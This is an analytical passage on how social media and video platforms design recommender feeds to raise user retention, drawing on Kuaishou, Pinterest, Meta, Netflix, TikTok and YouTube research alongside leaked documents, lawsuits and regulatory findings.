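A surrogate is a quick measure used in place of a slower one that it predicts. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may test a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting years to count strokes. For a feed, the surrogate should be easier to connect to a recommendation than a visit months later is, and improving the surrogate should also improve retention.

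Wang, Sharma and colleagues at Google looked for behavior in the first four weeks that distinguished people who later became frequent visitors from those who didn't. The best predictors were the variety of topics people watched and how soon they returned to the home page. Given one person who became a frequent visitor and one who didn't, their model scored the first higher 69 percent of the time. Among people who had watched similar numbers of items, this fell to between 57 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

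The team then changed the reward in a recommender that used reinforcement learning. One version multiplied the usual reward for an item by

e^(5 × change in entropy)

Entropy measures how evenly a person's viewing is spread over topics. It equals −Σ p ln(p), where p is each topic's share of the past two weeks' viewing. If someone has watched eight football videos and two about baking, another football video gets 0.88 times its usual reward, a third baking video 1.53 times, and a first woodworking video 3.65 times. A video the person doesn't watch still gets no reward.

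Another version gave an item 11 times its usual reward if the person watched it and then returned to the home page within a set time to watch something else properly. In live tests, both this version and the one that rewarded variety increased visits. The effect of rewarding variety grew during the test, while the effect of rewarding returns to the home page came mainly from people who had visited rarely.

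Wang, Sharma and colleagues argue that a predictor is more likely to be a cause if it remains important when they resample the users. Resampling can't show this, because a hidden cause of both the predictor and the outcome would be present in every sample. For example, someone who has just retired has time to watch more varied videos now and to visit more often five months later. The live tests are much better evidence, because users were randomly assigned to the new reward. But returning quickly to the home page is nearly the same as visiting often, so it is less surprising that rewarding one increased the other.

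### When a surrogate is valid

A good prediction isn't enough. Chetty, Athey and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one forecast of a long-term effect. For a feed, the main condition for this to work is that the ranking affects later retention only through the surrogates. If T is the ranking a person gets, S the surrogates and Y later retention, then

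P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

People with the same surrogate values must be equally likely to stay whether they get the new ranking or the old one. The relationship between the surrogates and retention must also be the same in the experiment as in the records the company learned it from.

Suppose that 60 percent of people who save something return the next week, compared with 50 percent of those who save nothing. A new ranking raises the share who save from 20 to 30 percent, so the surrogate predicts a gain of 1 percentage point in return visits (0.10 × 10). If half of the gap exists only because keen users save more, the true gain is 0.5 points. If the new ranking also gets some of those saves by showing misleading pictures, and the disappointment lowers return visits by 0.8 points, the net effect is a fall of 0.3 points, but a team that looked only at saves would still launch the ranking.

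Another problem is that a new ranking stays in place after the test and keeps affecting people after the company has measured the surrogates, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. A repetitive feed may do no visible harm in two weeks but may drive people away over six months. The paper's method forecasts the long-term effect from users' attributes, their short-term behavior and the treatment they receive over time. It outperformed earlier methods on two experiments at the Chinese messaging service WeChat, each with more than a million users.

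Netflix (2024) reports that a new model may do better on the proxy reward (the surrogate that Netflix trains on) and still leave members less satisfied in the long run. This can happen because a stronger model is better at finding titles that score well on the proxy for the wrong reasons. Netflix refines the reward until the live results also improve. This is reasonable, but if a team tries enough versions, one will look good by luck, so the team needs to run a new test on the version it picks.

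Netflix still trains on surrogates. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) presents a Netflix ranking model built on a language model that reads a member's viewing history as text. Its stated goal is to rank titles by their long-term value to the member, but it is trained on long plays and strong explicit feedback, with rewards that set how much each example counts.

A platform can also use a surrogate only until the real result arrives. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) covers services that try out new content but must wait weeks to observe the full reward. If the goal were active days in the next month, for example, the system would make an estimate from the first few days and revise it as more data came in. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, this method worked better than using only quick measures or waiting for the full result.

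### Learning the weights from retention

A platform can also avoid having to credit single posts by learning which weights in its value function bring people back. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, tried this at ShareChat, an Indian social media company. For three weeks they ranked the feeds of 4.5 million users with randomly varied weights on predictions of actions such as likes, shares and views. They could then estimate how a new set of weights would perform by looking at users whose weights were close to it.

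When a platform varies many weights at once, few users get a set close to the current weights. If it draws each of eight weights at random, with equal probability across a range, only 17 percent of users (0.8⁸) have all eight in the middle four-fifths of their ranges. The paper recommends drawing the weights from a bell curve instead, which puts more users near the current weights.

Even with millions of users, retention was too noisy to learn from. The margin of error for the new weights included a 300 percent increase in retained users, which no change in ranking could produce. The team therefore replaced retention with a learned combination of metrics, chosen because it would have given clear and correct results in the company's past A/B tests.

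In a 14-day live test with 6.4 million users, this combined measure rose by 0.04 to 0.27 percent (the 95 percent interval). Next-day return changed by between −0.05 and +0.07 percent, so there may have been no effect on retention. In a second test, with 10 million users of another app and separate weights for each of its feeds, the combined measure also rose, and next-day return increased by 0.01 to 0.25 percent.

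### Kuaishou's reinforcement learning system

Reinforcement learning can also use the return visit itself as the reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a Kuaishou system that learns across many sessions, whereas the later Pinterest system of Ben Ayed and colleagues looked only within one. Four definitions specify what the Kuaishou system learns:

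- The state is what the system knows when the app requests more videos, including the user's profile, responses to recent videos and the candidates available.
- The action is a choice of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. The value function then picks six videos.
- The reward is based on the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, which the system tries to make as short as possible.
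- The discount is 0.95 per session, so later gaps count for less.

X's published weights are fixed numbers, but this system can choose different weights for Juan and Ana, and change them during a session. It tries to minimize

T₁ + 0.95 T₂ + 0.95² T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time away after this session, T₂ the time away after the next, and so on. The fifteenth gap counts about half as much as the first. There is no discount between requests within a session. If there were, a session of 20 requests would by itself cut the weight of everything after it to 36 percent, and after five such sessions the system would ignore the future almost completely.

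To learn which weights lead to an early return, the system trains a neural network called a critic. Given a state and a choice of weights, the critic estimates the total time the user will spend away in the future. At the last request of a session, training moves this estimate toward the gap before the next session plus 0.95 times the estimate for that session. At earlier requests, it moves the estimate toward the one for the following request, so over many sessions the earlier estimates come to reflect the gap too. The system also trains a second network, the actor, to choose weights that lower the critic's estimate.

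Much of the gap between a user's visits has nothing to do with the feed, so the system divides the actual time away by the predicted time. If it predicts that Juan will be away for at least five hours and he returns after two, the ratio is 0.4. If he returns after eight hours, it is 1.6. The system caps the ratio at 3 so that someone who goes on holiday doesn't distort the training. It also trains separate actors for more and less active users, because frequent visitors would otherwise dominate the training.

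Return visits are still too rare and late to train the actor by themselves. Cai and colleagues therefore add immediate rewards for watch time, likes, follows, comments and shares, plus a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. These additions make learning easier, but they mean the system isn't trained on retention alone.

Before the live test, the team built a simulator from a public dataset. In the simulator, the new system raised next-day return from 58.7 percent under a standard method of searching for weights to 61.8 percent, a relative gain of 5.3 percent. In the live app, the gain over the same method was 0.053 percent, one-hundredth of the simulated gain, so real users were evidently much harder to bring back than simulated ones.

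The gains in the live test grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. By then people were opening the app 0.45 percent more often, and daily active users were up 0.2 percent. If both figures are averages over everyone in the test, more than half of the extra visits came on days when people would have opened the app anyway. That fits the objective, which rewards any shorter gap between visits. The formula strongly favors someone who checks the app every hour over someone who watches for an hour every evening and is then away for 23 hours, even though both are daily users.

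### Later results at Kuaishou

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a viewer's continuing relationship with each author. *SWIM* (2026) uses data on whole sessions to train a model that picks the best of about 70 possible lists of videos.

| Work | Live test | Change in retention | Other changes |
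|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | More than 100 days | Next-day +0.053%, seven-day +0.063% | Daily users +0.2%, app opens +0.45% |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs* | November to December 2024 | Weekly +0.021% | Time in app +0.083% |
| *SWIM* | 7 days | Seven-day +0.048% | Time in app +0.351% |

Each test compared a new method with a different existing method, so the table doesn't rank the new methods. The 95 percent interval for retention in *SWIM* runs from 0.01 to 0.09 percent, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The interval for time in the app, 0.27 to 0.42 percent, is much narrower relative to the size of the gain.

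According to the 2025 paper, even a 0.02 percent gain in retention means millions of additional active users at Kuaishou's scale. This can't be right, because the app has a little over 400 million daily users, and 0.02 percent of that is about 80,000.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Pinterest has tried to optimize for long-term engagement without reinforcement learning, which needs large amounts of data and a reward designed for each part of the site. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) credit a Pin with what the user does after it, then train ordinary prediction models to forecast this credit. Their method broadens that of Jiang and colleagues, who rewarded Pins that people would save and return to.

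To find out which actions deserved credit, the team studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4 percent of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team looked for differences in what people did on the day before this change.

Whether some behaviors were good signs for retention depended on how they were measured. Clicking on more Pins than usual was a good sign, but clicking on a larger share of the Pins seen was a bad one. The same was true of browsing many categories lightly. Saving Pins and following one Pin to related ones were good signs on both measures. A team that used raw clicks as a stand-in for retention would probably have rewarded scrolling further.

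The main reward adds up later actions in the session:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the next action, r₂ is the value of the action after that, and γ is the discount. Saves, downloads and screenshots have value, but just opening another Pin has none. For example, if a save has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9 (both numbers are invented), a Pin followed immediately by a save, and by another save three actions later, has a reward of 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73. The ranking formula adds the predicted reward to its usual predictions of immediate engagement, with weights chosen to keep immediate engagement about the same.

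Using this reward for deeper sessions on the home feed raised weekly active users by about 0.1 percent in a test of three to four weeks. Ranking notifications in a similar way raised them by about 0.11 percent. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues call the results statistically significant but give no confidence intervals.

Pinterest also tried penalizing Pins that people open and close in less than a second without doing anything useful afterwards. The first version improved average home feed results, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less regular users. For them, useful actions became likely after about half a second, so the penalty counted some good Pins as bad. Pinterest lowered the threshold for these users to half a second and tested the penalty again for a month.

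This time, trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. Successful sessions, those with at least one action such as a save or a search, rose by 0.16 percent, and unsuccessful ones fell by 0.40 percent. Some of the change may therefore come from visits that would have happened anyway but now included an action. Total sessions rose only if fewer than 29 percent were unsuccessful to begin with, and the paper doesn't report that share.

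### Asking people whether they will return

Platforms can also use item-level surveys, which ask a user about one post. Chang and colleagues' YouTube Shorts model is trained partly on satisfaction surveys. Its final score leaves out how actively people respond, because an active response may be a complaint.

When Cunningham and colleagues wrote in 2024, there was no public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Meta has since provided some. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected 63,708 answers to a question about how likely people were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely.

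Separate surveys asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time (76,263 answers) and how well it matched their interests (58,872 answers). All three surveys ran in a video feed in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped. A survey shown only after completed videos would have missed many of the videos people liked least.

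The team then predicted whether each person would watch more than a minimal number of videos the next day. The basic model used 28 days of past activity, activity on the same day, details of the video and the user's response to it, and demographic data. Adding the survey answers had these effects on the share of correct predictions:

| Information used | All users | Users with little history |
|---|---|---|
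| Basic model | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Basic model and "would return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Basic model and "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Basic model and "matches my interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

One answer about one video removed almost a quarter of the errors, while the answer to the "worth your time" question added nothing, even though answers to the two questions were fairly closely correlated (0.63).

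Answers to the new question may depend more on the person than on the video. The question is about returning to the platform, and people know things about their own plans that the activity data can't show. If Juan is about to go on holiday without his phone, he may answer "unlikely" after any video. His answer helps predict whether he will visit tomorrow but doesn't help choose between two videos. "Worth your time" is less affected by such plans because it is only about the video.

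The answers seem to depend partly on content. For videos about learning or DIY, they correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with "matches my interests" (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the order was reversed. But this doesn't show how much of the improvement in prediction comes from the video. Comparing the same person's answers about several random videos would be a better test.

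### From answers to ranking

Almost no views come with a survey answer, so Meta trained a model to predict the answer for any viewer and video. It counts "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two negative answers as a no, and leaves out neutral ones. Its inputs include the feed's existing engagement predictions and signs of negative feedback, so the surveys mostly change how the system combines information it already had.

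The increase from 78 to 83 percent doesn't carry over to the feed, because it came from real answers and the ranking uses predicted ones. According to Bakhshi and colleagues, the answers share little information with any engagement signal. This makes them worth collecting, but probably also hard to predict from engagement.

If p is the predicted chance of a yes, the final score is

- base score + α, if p is above 0.76
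- base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
- base score, otherwise

Meta doesn't publish α and β, but if α were 0.05 and β were 0.5, a video with a base score of 0.40 would rise to 0.45 at p = 0.80, stay at 0.40 at p = 0.60, and fall to 0.31 at p = 0.20. The boost is the same size for every video above the upper threshold, while the demotion grows as p falls.

Meta set the upper threshold so that 80 percent of its positive predictions would be correct, and the lower threshold so that 60 percent of its negative predictions would be correct. About 40 percent of demotions therefore affect videos the viewer would have answered yes about. Making the demotion small just below the lower threshold limits the damage from these mistakes.

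### The 14-day test

Meta tested the rule in a live feed for two weeks and reported these changes, with 95 percent margins of error:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (±0.026) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (±0.085) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (±0.100) |
| Viewers choosing "not interested" | −2.6% (±1.3) |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% (±0.095) |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% (±0.11) |

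The 0.030 percent gain in sessions is very small. Someone who opens the app five times a day would open it one extra time every 667 days. Across a billion such users, that would still add 1.5 million sessions a day, which explains why a company would care about it.

The gain in sessions is also uncertain. The interval runs from 0.004 to 0.056 percent, so the true gain could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. If the new ranking had no effect on sessions, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2.4 percent of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single measure chosen in advance, but the paper lists only the statistically significant changes among the many measures it tracked, and checking more measures makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. The fall in negative feedback is about 16 times its margin of error, so chance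 can't explain it.

Two weeks may also be too short to see the full effect. Platform staff say that daily active users take a month to show half of the final effect. If sessions respond as slowly, the average effect over the first 14 days is only about 15 percent of the final one, and a gain of 0.03 percent would grow to about 0.2 percent. It could equally fade, as the effect of Pinterest's badges did. Sessions per user also differs from next-day return, the outcome that the surveys predicted so well, because it rises if people open the app twice on a day when they would have opened it once.

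Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) posted a preprint with the same survey data, prediction results and live test as the version published in May 2026, but with stronger claims. The preprint presented the survey answers as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published version, whose title still refers to capturing long-term user value, describes "short-horizon retention outcomes" instead and adds that the results "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects".

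The published version also corrects two confidence intervals that didn't contain the correlations they were given for. The preprint reported a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" but an interval from 0.71 to 0.75, which is now 0.61 to 0.65. The interval for "matches my interests" had the same problem. These corrections don't affect the live test.

Meta compared the new rule with its existing ranking, not with a similar rule trained on another question. A model trained on "worth your time" answers might also have demoted unpleasant videos and reduced complaints, even though those answers didn't help predict who would return. The test therefore supports adding survey predictions to a feed, but it doesn't show that asking about return visits works better than asking whether a video was worth watching. Meta also applied the boost and the demotion together. The large fall in complaints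 suggests the demotion caused much of the improvement, and testing each separately would show whether the boost brings anyone back.

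## What company records show about the main objective

Kuaishou rewards its ranking system when people return sooner, and Meta has tested predictions of whether viewers will come back. But a company can build such systems and still care more about something else. The evidence on what the large platforms want comes from statements to investors, leaked documents, court testimony and the recollections of former employees, none of which is fully reliable. Executives choose what to tell investors, although securities law punishes false statements. Employees write more frankly for one another, but a leaked document may reflect only one team's view. Witnesses in a lawsuit are under oath but often have an interest in the result.

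Time spent and return visits tend to rise together, so most company statements are consistent with putting either one first. Decisions to give up one measure to protect another are better evidence of a company's main objective, but few are public.

### Netflix

Netflix executives Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that the company compares recommendation algorithms by how many members cancel and how much members watch. They estimated that personalization and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year, largely because fewer members left. The monthly cancellation rate was already in the low single digits of percent, and many cancellations came from failed payments.

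In practice, only the largest tests can detect a change in retention. If half of the members in a test stay, detecting a difference of 0.1 percentage points takes about two million members per group. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt reported that viewing time correlates strongly with retention and is easier to change, so Netflix also relies on viewing time. In a 2024 engineering post on long-term satisfaction, Netflix added that retention changes mainly among members who are close to cancelling, and that it can be measured only once a month for each account.

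In its April 2024 letter to shareholders, Netflix named revenue and operating margin as its primary financial measures and called time spent its best proxy for customer satisfaction. It also said it would stop reporting quarterly subscriber numbers starting in 2025.

Even at Netflix, retention is a means to revenue, and the two can conflict. Suppose Netflix raises a $15 monthly fee to $17 and cancellations rise from 2 to 2.2 percent a month. Expected revenue per member rises from 15/0.02 = $750 to 17/0.022 = $773. A company that put retention above everything else would refuse this price increase, even though it raises revenue. For the recommendation team, which doesn't set prices, keeping members and earning revenue are nearly the same goal.

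### TikTok

"TikTok Algo 101" is the most explicit of the leaked documents. According to Ben Smith's 2021 article in The New York Times, the document describes adding daily active users as the company's "ultimate goal". The feed optimizes retention and time spent to reach that goal. The document also lists four kinds of value the algorithm should serve: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic.

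Daily active users include both new and returning users, so a company can raise the total for a while by advertising for new users even as existing ones leave. Once most potential users have tried the app, the total depends mainly on retention.

Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer who read the document for Smith, concluded instead that watch time was the key to the system, and that the system tried to get people addicted rather than give them what they wanted. The formula partly supports him, since two of its four terms concern playing the video. But a term in a ranking formula may only be a proxy for a goal that takes longer to measure, so the formula can't show whether TikTok's leaders valued watch time or that goal more.

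More documents came out in October 2024 because some passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok were not properly blacked out. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported that a tool for limiting screen time had cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. TikTok had judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. A project manager had written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint contained cherry-picked, misleading quotes and outdated documents taken out of context.

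These passages show that people at TikTok wanted to keep this tool from reducing time spent. They don't show whether TikTok would have accepted less time in exchange for more frequent visits.

### YouTube

In 2012, YouTube set a company-wide goal of one billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level at the time. It reached the goal in October 2016. Cristos Goodrow describes the goal in a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

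Total hours aren't the same as long sessions, because they also depend on how many people visit:

total hours = daily viewers × hours per viewer

A change that made each viewer stay 5 percent longer but drove away 5 percent of viewers would leave total viewing time almost unchanged (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). YouTube's goal therefore gave a percentage gain in retention only as much weight as the same percentage gain in viewing time per viewer. Cunningham, an economist who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, says that leaders value retention much more than that.

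Goodrow has consistently denied that YouTube sought watch time for its own sake. He points to the company's demotion of tabloid-style videos, which it kept in place even though watch time fell at first. According to AFP, he told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that the goal was value to viewers, not addiction. Outsiders can't easily check that value because YouTube has not published a measure of it that they could compare with hours watched.

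### X

In February 2021, before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter told investors that it aimed to increase the number of daily users who could see adverts from 192 million at the end of 2020 to at least 315 million by the end of 2023. Like TikTok's goal, this combined keeping existing users with recruiting new ones.

Musk replaced it with "unregretted user-seconds". He has not published a definition or explained how X would measure regret, but the phrase describes total time, adjusted for quality. Unlike a count of daily active users, this total doesn't rise when people spread the same time over more days.

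In October 2023, Musk said that posts with links got less attention because X's algorithm was meant to optimize time spent on the site, and people who click a link leave. In January 2025, he wrote that too much negative content was reaching people, which increased user time but not unregretted user time.

X's published weights include a small reward for each second of viewing and large penalties for actions such as muting an author, but no weight for predicted regret. The penalties may capture some regret, but most people who regret twenty minutes of scrolling don't mute anyone. X's boost for accounts that follow each other is better evidence that the company values more than users' time, because it kept the boost despite a 0.13 percent fall in time spent.

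### Facebook and Instagram before 2026

Meta says publicly that it doesn't try to maximize the time people spend on Facebook. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in the 2021 essay *You and the Algorithm* that Facebook's ranking aims to show people what they find most meaningful, not to keep them on their phones for hours.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the plaintiff's lawyer in the Los Angeles trial showed Mark Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by double-digit percentages. The lawyer contrasted these with Zuckerberg's 2024 statement to Congress that Meta didn't give its teams the goal of maximizing time. Zuckerberg answered that the company used to have such goals but had since changed its approach.

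Press reports of the same hearing described an Instagram document that listed milestones for daily use of 40 minutes per user in 2023 and 46 minutes in 2026, an increase of 15 percent. These milestones may have been forecasts rather than targets, but Instagram's managers were still planning around time spent in the app years after the emails.

The best evidence that Facebook could put return visits ahead of other goals comes from an experiment that The New York Times described in November 2020. Facebook had surveyed users about whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. When it demoted posts that the model predicted users would rate as bad, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. In an internal summary, Facebook called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to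 try a different approach." The company then approved a weaker version of the demotion, which did not reduce sessions.

Facebook may also have accepted less time spent in 2018 to protect retention, since staff feared losing users altogether. Early that year, Zuckerberg told investors that the company had already cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about 5 percent, partly by showing fewer viral videos. The cut was about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. He argued that closer connections between people would make the business stronger in the long run. Facebook did not publish the effect on return visits.

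### What Meta told investors in 2026

Meta features time spent prominently in what it tells shareholders. On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta (2026) named delivering engaging experiences and earning money from that engagement as two factors behind its revenue. To illustrate the first, finance chief Susan Li reported that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, mostly because of better recommendations. Time spent on Facebook video had grown by 9 percent.

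Li also gave a rare public figure for visits. Meta's largest single ranking improvement to that point for Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised the number of sessions on Instagram by 0.15 percent. The improvement was a new model that uses more of each person's history. With that increase, someone who opens the app five times a day would open it one extra time every 133 days. The increase was still five times the gain from the survey-based ranking that Bakhshi and colleagues tested in a Meta video feed. Early results from applying the same approach to Instagram's main feed looked similar.

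On the call, Meta gave no margin of error, test length or change in daily users for the Reels release, so the extra sessions don't necessarily mean extra active days. Li said reshares and time spent had grown especially strongly and called both "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". On this view, time spent is partly evidence that people are seeing what they want, so Meta can increase it and improve the feed at the same time.

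The third-quarter figures again mostly measured time. According to the call transcript quoted in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026), time per Instagram user had reached a record, and ranking changes had raised time spent on Reels by more than 4 percent. Li attributed part of this gain to a model that ranks sequences of Reels together instead of scoring each one independently, and part to more detailed watch-time data. Hutchinson reports no matching figure for sessions. A year earlier, Meta (2025) had credited ranking improvements with 5 percent more time on Facebook and 10 percent more on Threads, its text app.

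One reason for this emphasis is that Meta has few people left to recruit. Its apps had an average of 3.60 billion daily users in June 2026, according to PPC Land, only 3 percent more than a year before. Over the same year, the number of adverts shown rose by 14 percent and the average price of an advert by 12 percent. Dividing the growth in adverts by the growth in users gives

1.14 / 1.03 ≈ 1.11

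The average daily user therefore saw about 11 percent more adverts. Some of this increase came from users spending more time and some from Meta placing more adverts in the same amount of content. More use and more advertising per person contributed far more to Meta's growth than additional users did.

Meta's presentations may understate how much its leaders care about retention compared with time spent. If ranking stops 20 million people from leaving, the number of users stays the same, so investors see no growth. They do see growth when the people who stayed make longer visits.

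Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26 percent, while operating profit fell 37 percent to $13.0 billion. The company had warned that a legal settlement would cost about $10 billion that quarter, more than the $7.5 billion fall in profit. MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026) reports that the company was still adding users.

### The verdict in Los Angeles

In 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

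The trial is useful here mainly because executives had to answer questions about their own emails. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence had harmed one user, not which measure their leaders put first. A company could be liable for a feature it designed to increase revenue, visits or posting.

### The settlement in Oakland

States also sued Meta, and a trial brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026. The trial is a bellwether, a test case whose outcome can guide similar ones. The California Attorney General alleged that Meta designed features of Instagram and Facebook that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and that it misled people about the risks. PBS reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and defended the company's record on child safety.

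Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days after the trial began, before the jury had decided the case, and denied the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The judge signed the settlement on August 26 and gave Meta six months to change its products (PPC Land, 2026), so some changes may not appear until late February 2027. Claims by individuals and school districts can continue (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

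Some of the states' evidence concerned a conflict between revenue and users' interests. In 2020 Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, after research linked getting fewer likes with worse mental health among some teenagers. The states alleged that Meta expected hiding the counts to cut its advertising revenue by 1 percent, and that it then decided not to hide them by default. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that Meta has long called the study's results inconclusive. If the states are right, revenue directly influenced the decision. The allegation doesn't specify whether Meta expected to lose the money through fewer visits, shorter visits or fewer posts.

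In its announcement of the settlement, Meta (2026) lists the new defaults for people under 18:

- They can spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can remove the limit.
- The apps block their feeds between midnight and 6 a.m.
- They receive a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use.
- Most push notifications stay off between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m.

Teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay and choose a non-personalized feed. Parents can require either setting.

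Meta puts the payment at about $18 billion over ten years. Bansal and Hendrix give $17.1 billion, and a separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). About $5.3 billion of it is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If they do, Meta's time limit will fall to one hour a day for each app. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". This is partly a public-health argument, but it would also fit a desire to avoid losing young users' time to rivals.

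The two-hour limit restricts time more than visits. A teenager could open Instagram 20 times a day for five minutes each time without reaching it. A company that cared mainly about habitual return visits would accept such a limit more easily than one that cared mainly about minutes. But Meta signed the settlement mid-trial, facing possible penalties, so the terms are weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

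### The European Commission and TikTok

European regulators have looked more at the effects of design than at companies' intentions. On February 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scroll can push people into "autopilot mode" by continually rewarding them with new videos. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

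The maximum fine is 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent. ByteDance reportedly hoped for turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion.

In its February announcement, the Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. A growth team would treat a rise in how often people open the app as a success, but the Commission thinks the same figure should have alerted TikTok to a risk. Both can be right, because some people open the app often because they enjoy it and others because they can't stop checking it.

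A second preliminary finding, about TikTok's For You feed, followed on November 6. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect", in which the system keeps recommending the same kind of harmful material. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told the company to change the feed. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, says the Commission was particularly concerned about young people and vulnerable adults. She argues for binding design rules instead of small fixes.

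Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. To find a breach, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risks properly, but it doesn't have to prove what the company's main objective was.

### Would leaders give up engagement for retention?

Cunningham's claim that leaders would trade a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention makes sense as business, even for a company that only wants revenue. Suppose each user brings in m dollars a month and a share c of users leaves each month. As with a Netflix subscription, the expected revenue from a user is m/c. If 2 percent leave each month, a change that cuts time spent, and with it advertising revenue, by 5 percent pays for itself if it lowers the share who leave to 1.9 percent:

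0.95m / 0.019 = m / 0.02

The company should therefore be willing to give up 5 percent of its users' time to keep one more user in every thousand each month. If it values each month's revenue 1 percent less than the previous month's, the acceptable loss falls to about 3.3 percent, which is still large. These rates are invented, and people who leave an app often come back, which would reduce the value of keeping them.

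The public record contains several decisions against which to check the claim.

| Decision | Engagement | Return visits | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time (2012) | Views −20% | Visitors about the same | Kept the change |
| Facebook shows fewer viral videos (2017–18) | Time about −5% | Not published | Kept the change |
| Facebook demotes posts "bad for the world" (2020) | Not published | Sessions fell | Weakened the demotion |
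| Facebook considers ending its reward for expected reshares (2020) | Zuckerberg resisted a material loss of interactions | Not published | Ended it only for civic and health posts |
| X boosts posts by mutuals (2026) | Time −0.13%, original posts +1.8% | Not published | Kept the change |
| Instagram updates Reels ranking (2026) | Time up | Sessions +0.15% | Kept the change |

The third decision fits Cunningham's claim best, since a fall in sessions was enough to weaken a change that staff otherwise liked. The second fits if Facebook was worried about people leaving. The fourth counts against the claim, because Zuckerberg was protecting a measure of engagement. Cunningham might reply that these interactions were valuable because they brought friends back, but retention doesn't appear in the leaked account of the meeting.

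The Reels update doesn't test the claim, because both measures rose and Meta didn't have to give up one for the other. No company in the six cases published a fall in engagement alongside a measured rise in return visits. The records therefore support a weaker version of the claim, that leaders sometimes accept less engagement and that a fall in visits can block a change. The only evidence of how much engagement they would give up for a given gain in retention comes from people like Cunningham who have worked with them.

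In his account, a team's targets can also differ from its leaders' preferences. Bonuses are one way to align the two. CNBC reported in February 2019 that Zuckerberg had changed the company-wide part of Facebook's bonus, which had depended partly on user growth, to reward progress on social problems, along with new products, support for businesses and more openness about the company's work. But a ranking team also needs a metric for judging each launch, and in 2020 Facebook was still judging proposed changes to its feed partly by their effect on meaningful social interactions.

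## Whether a feed that retains people serves them

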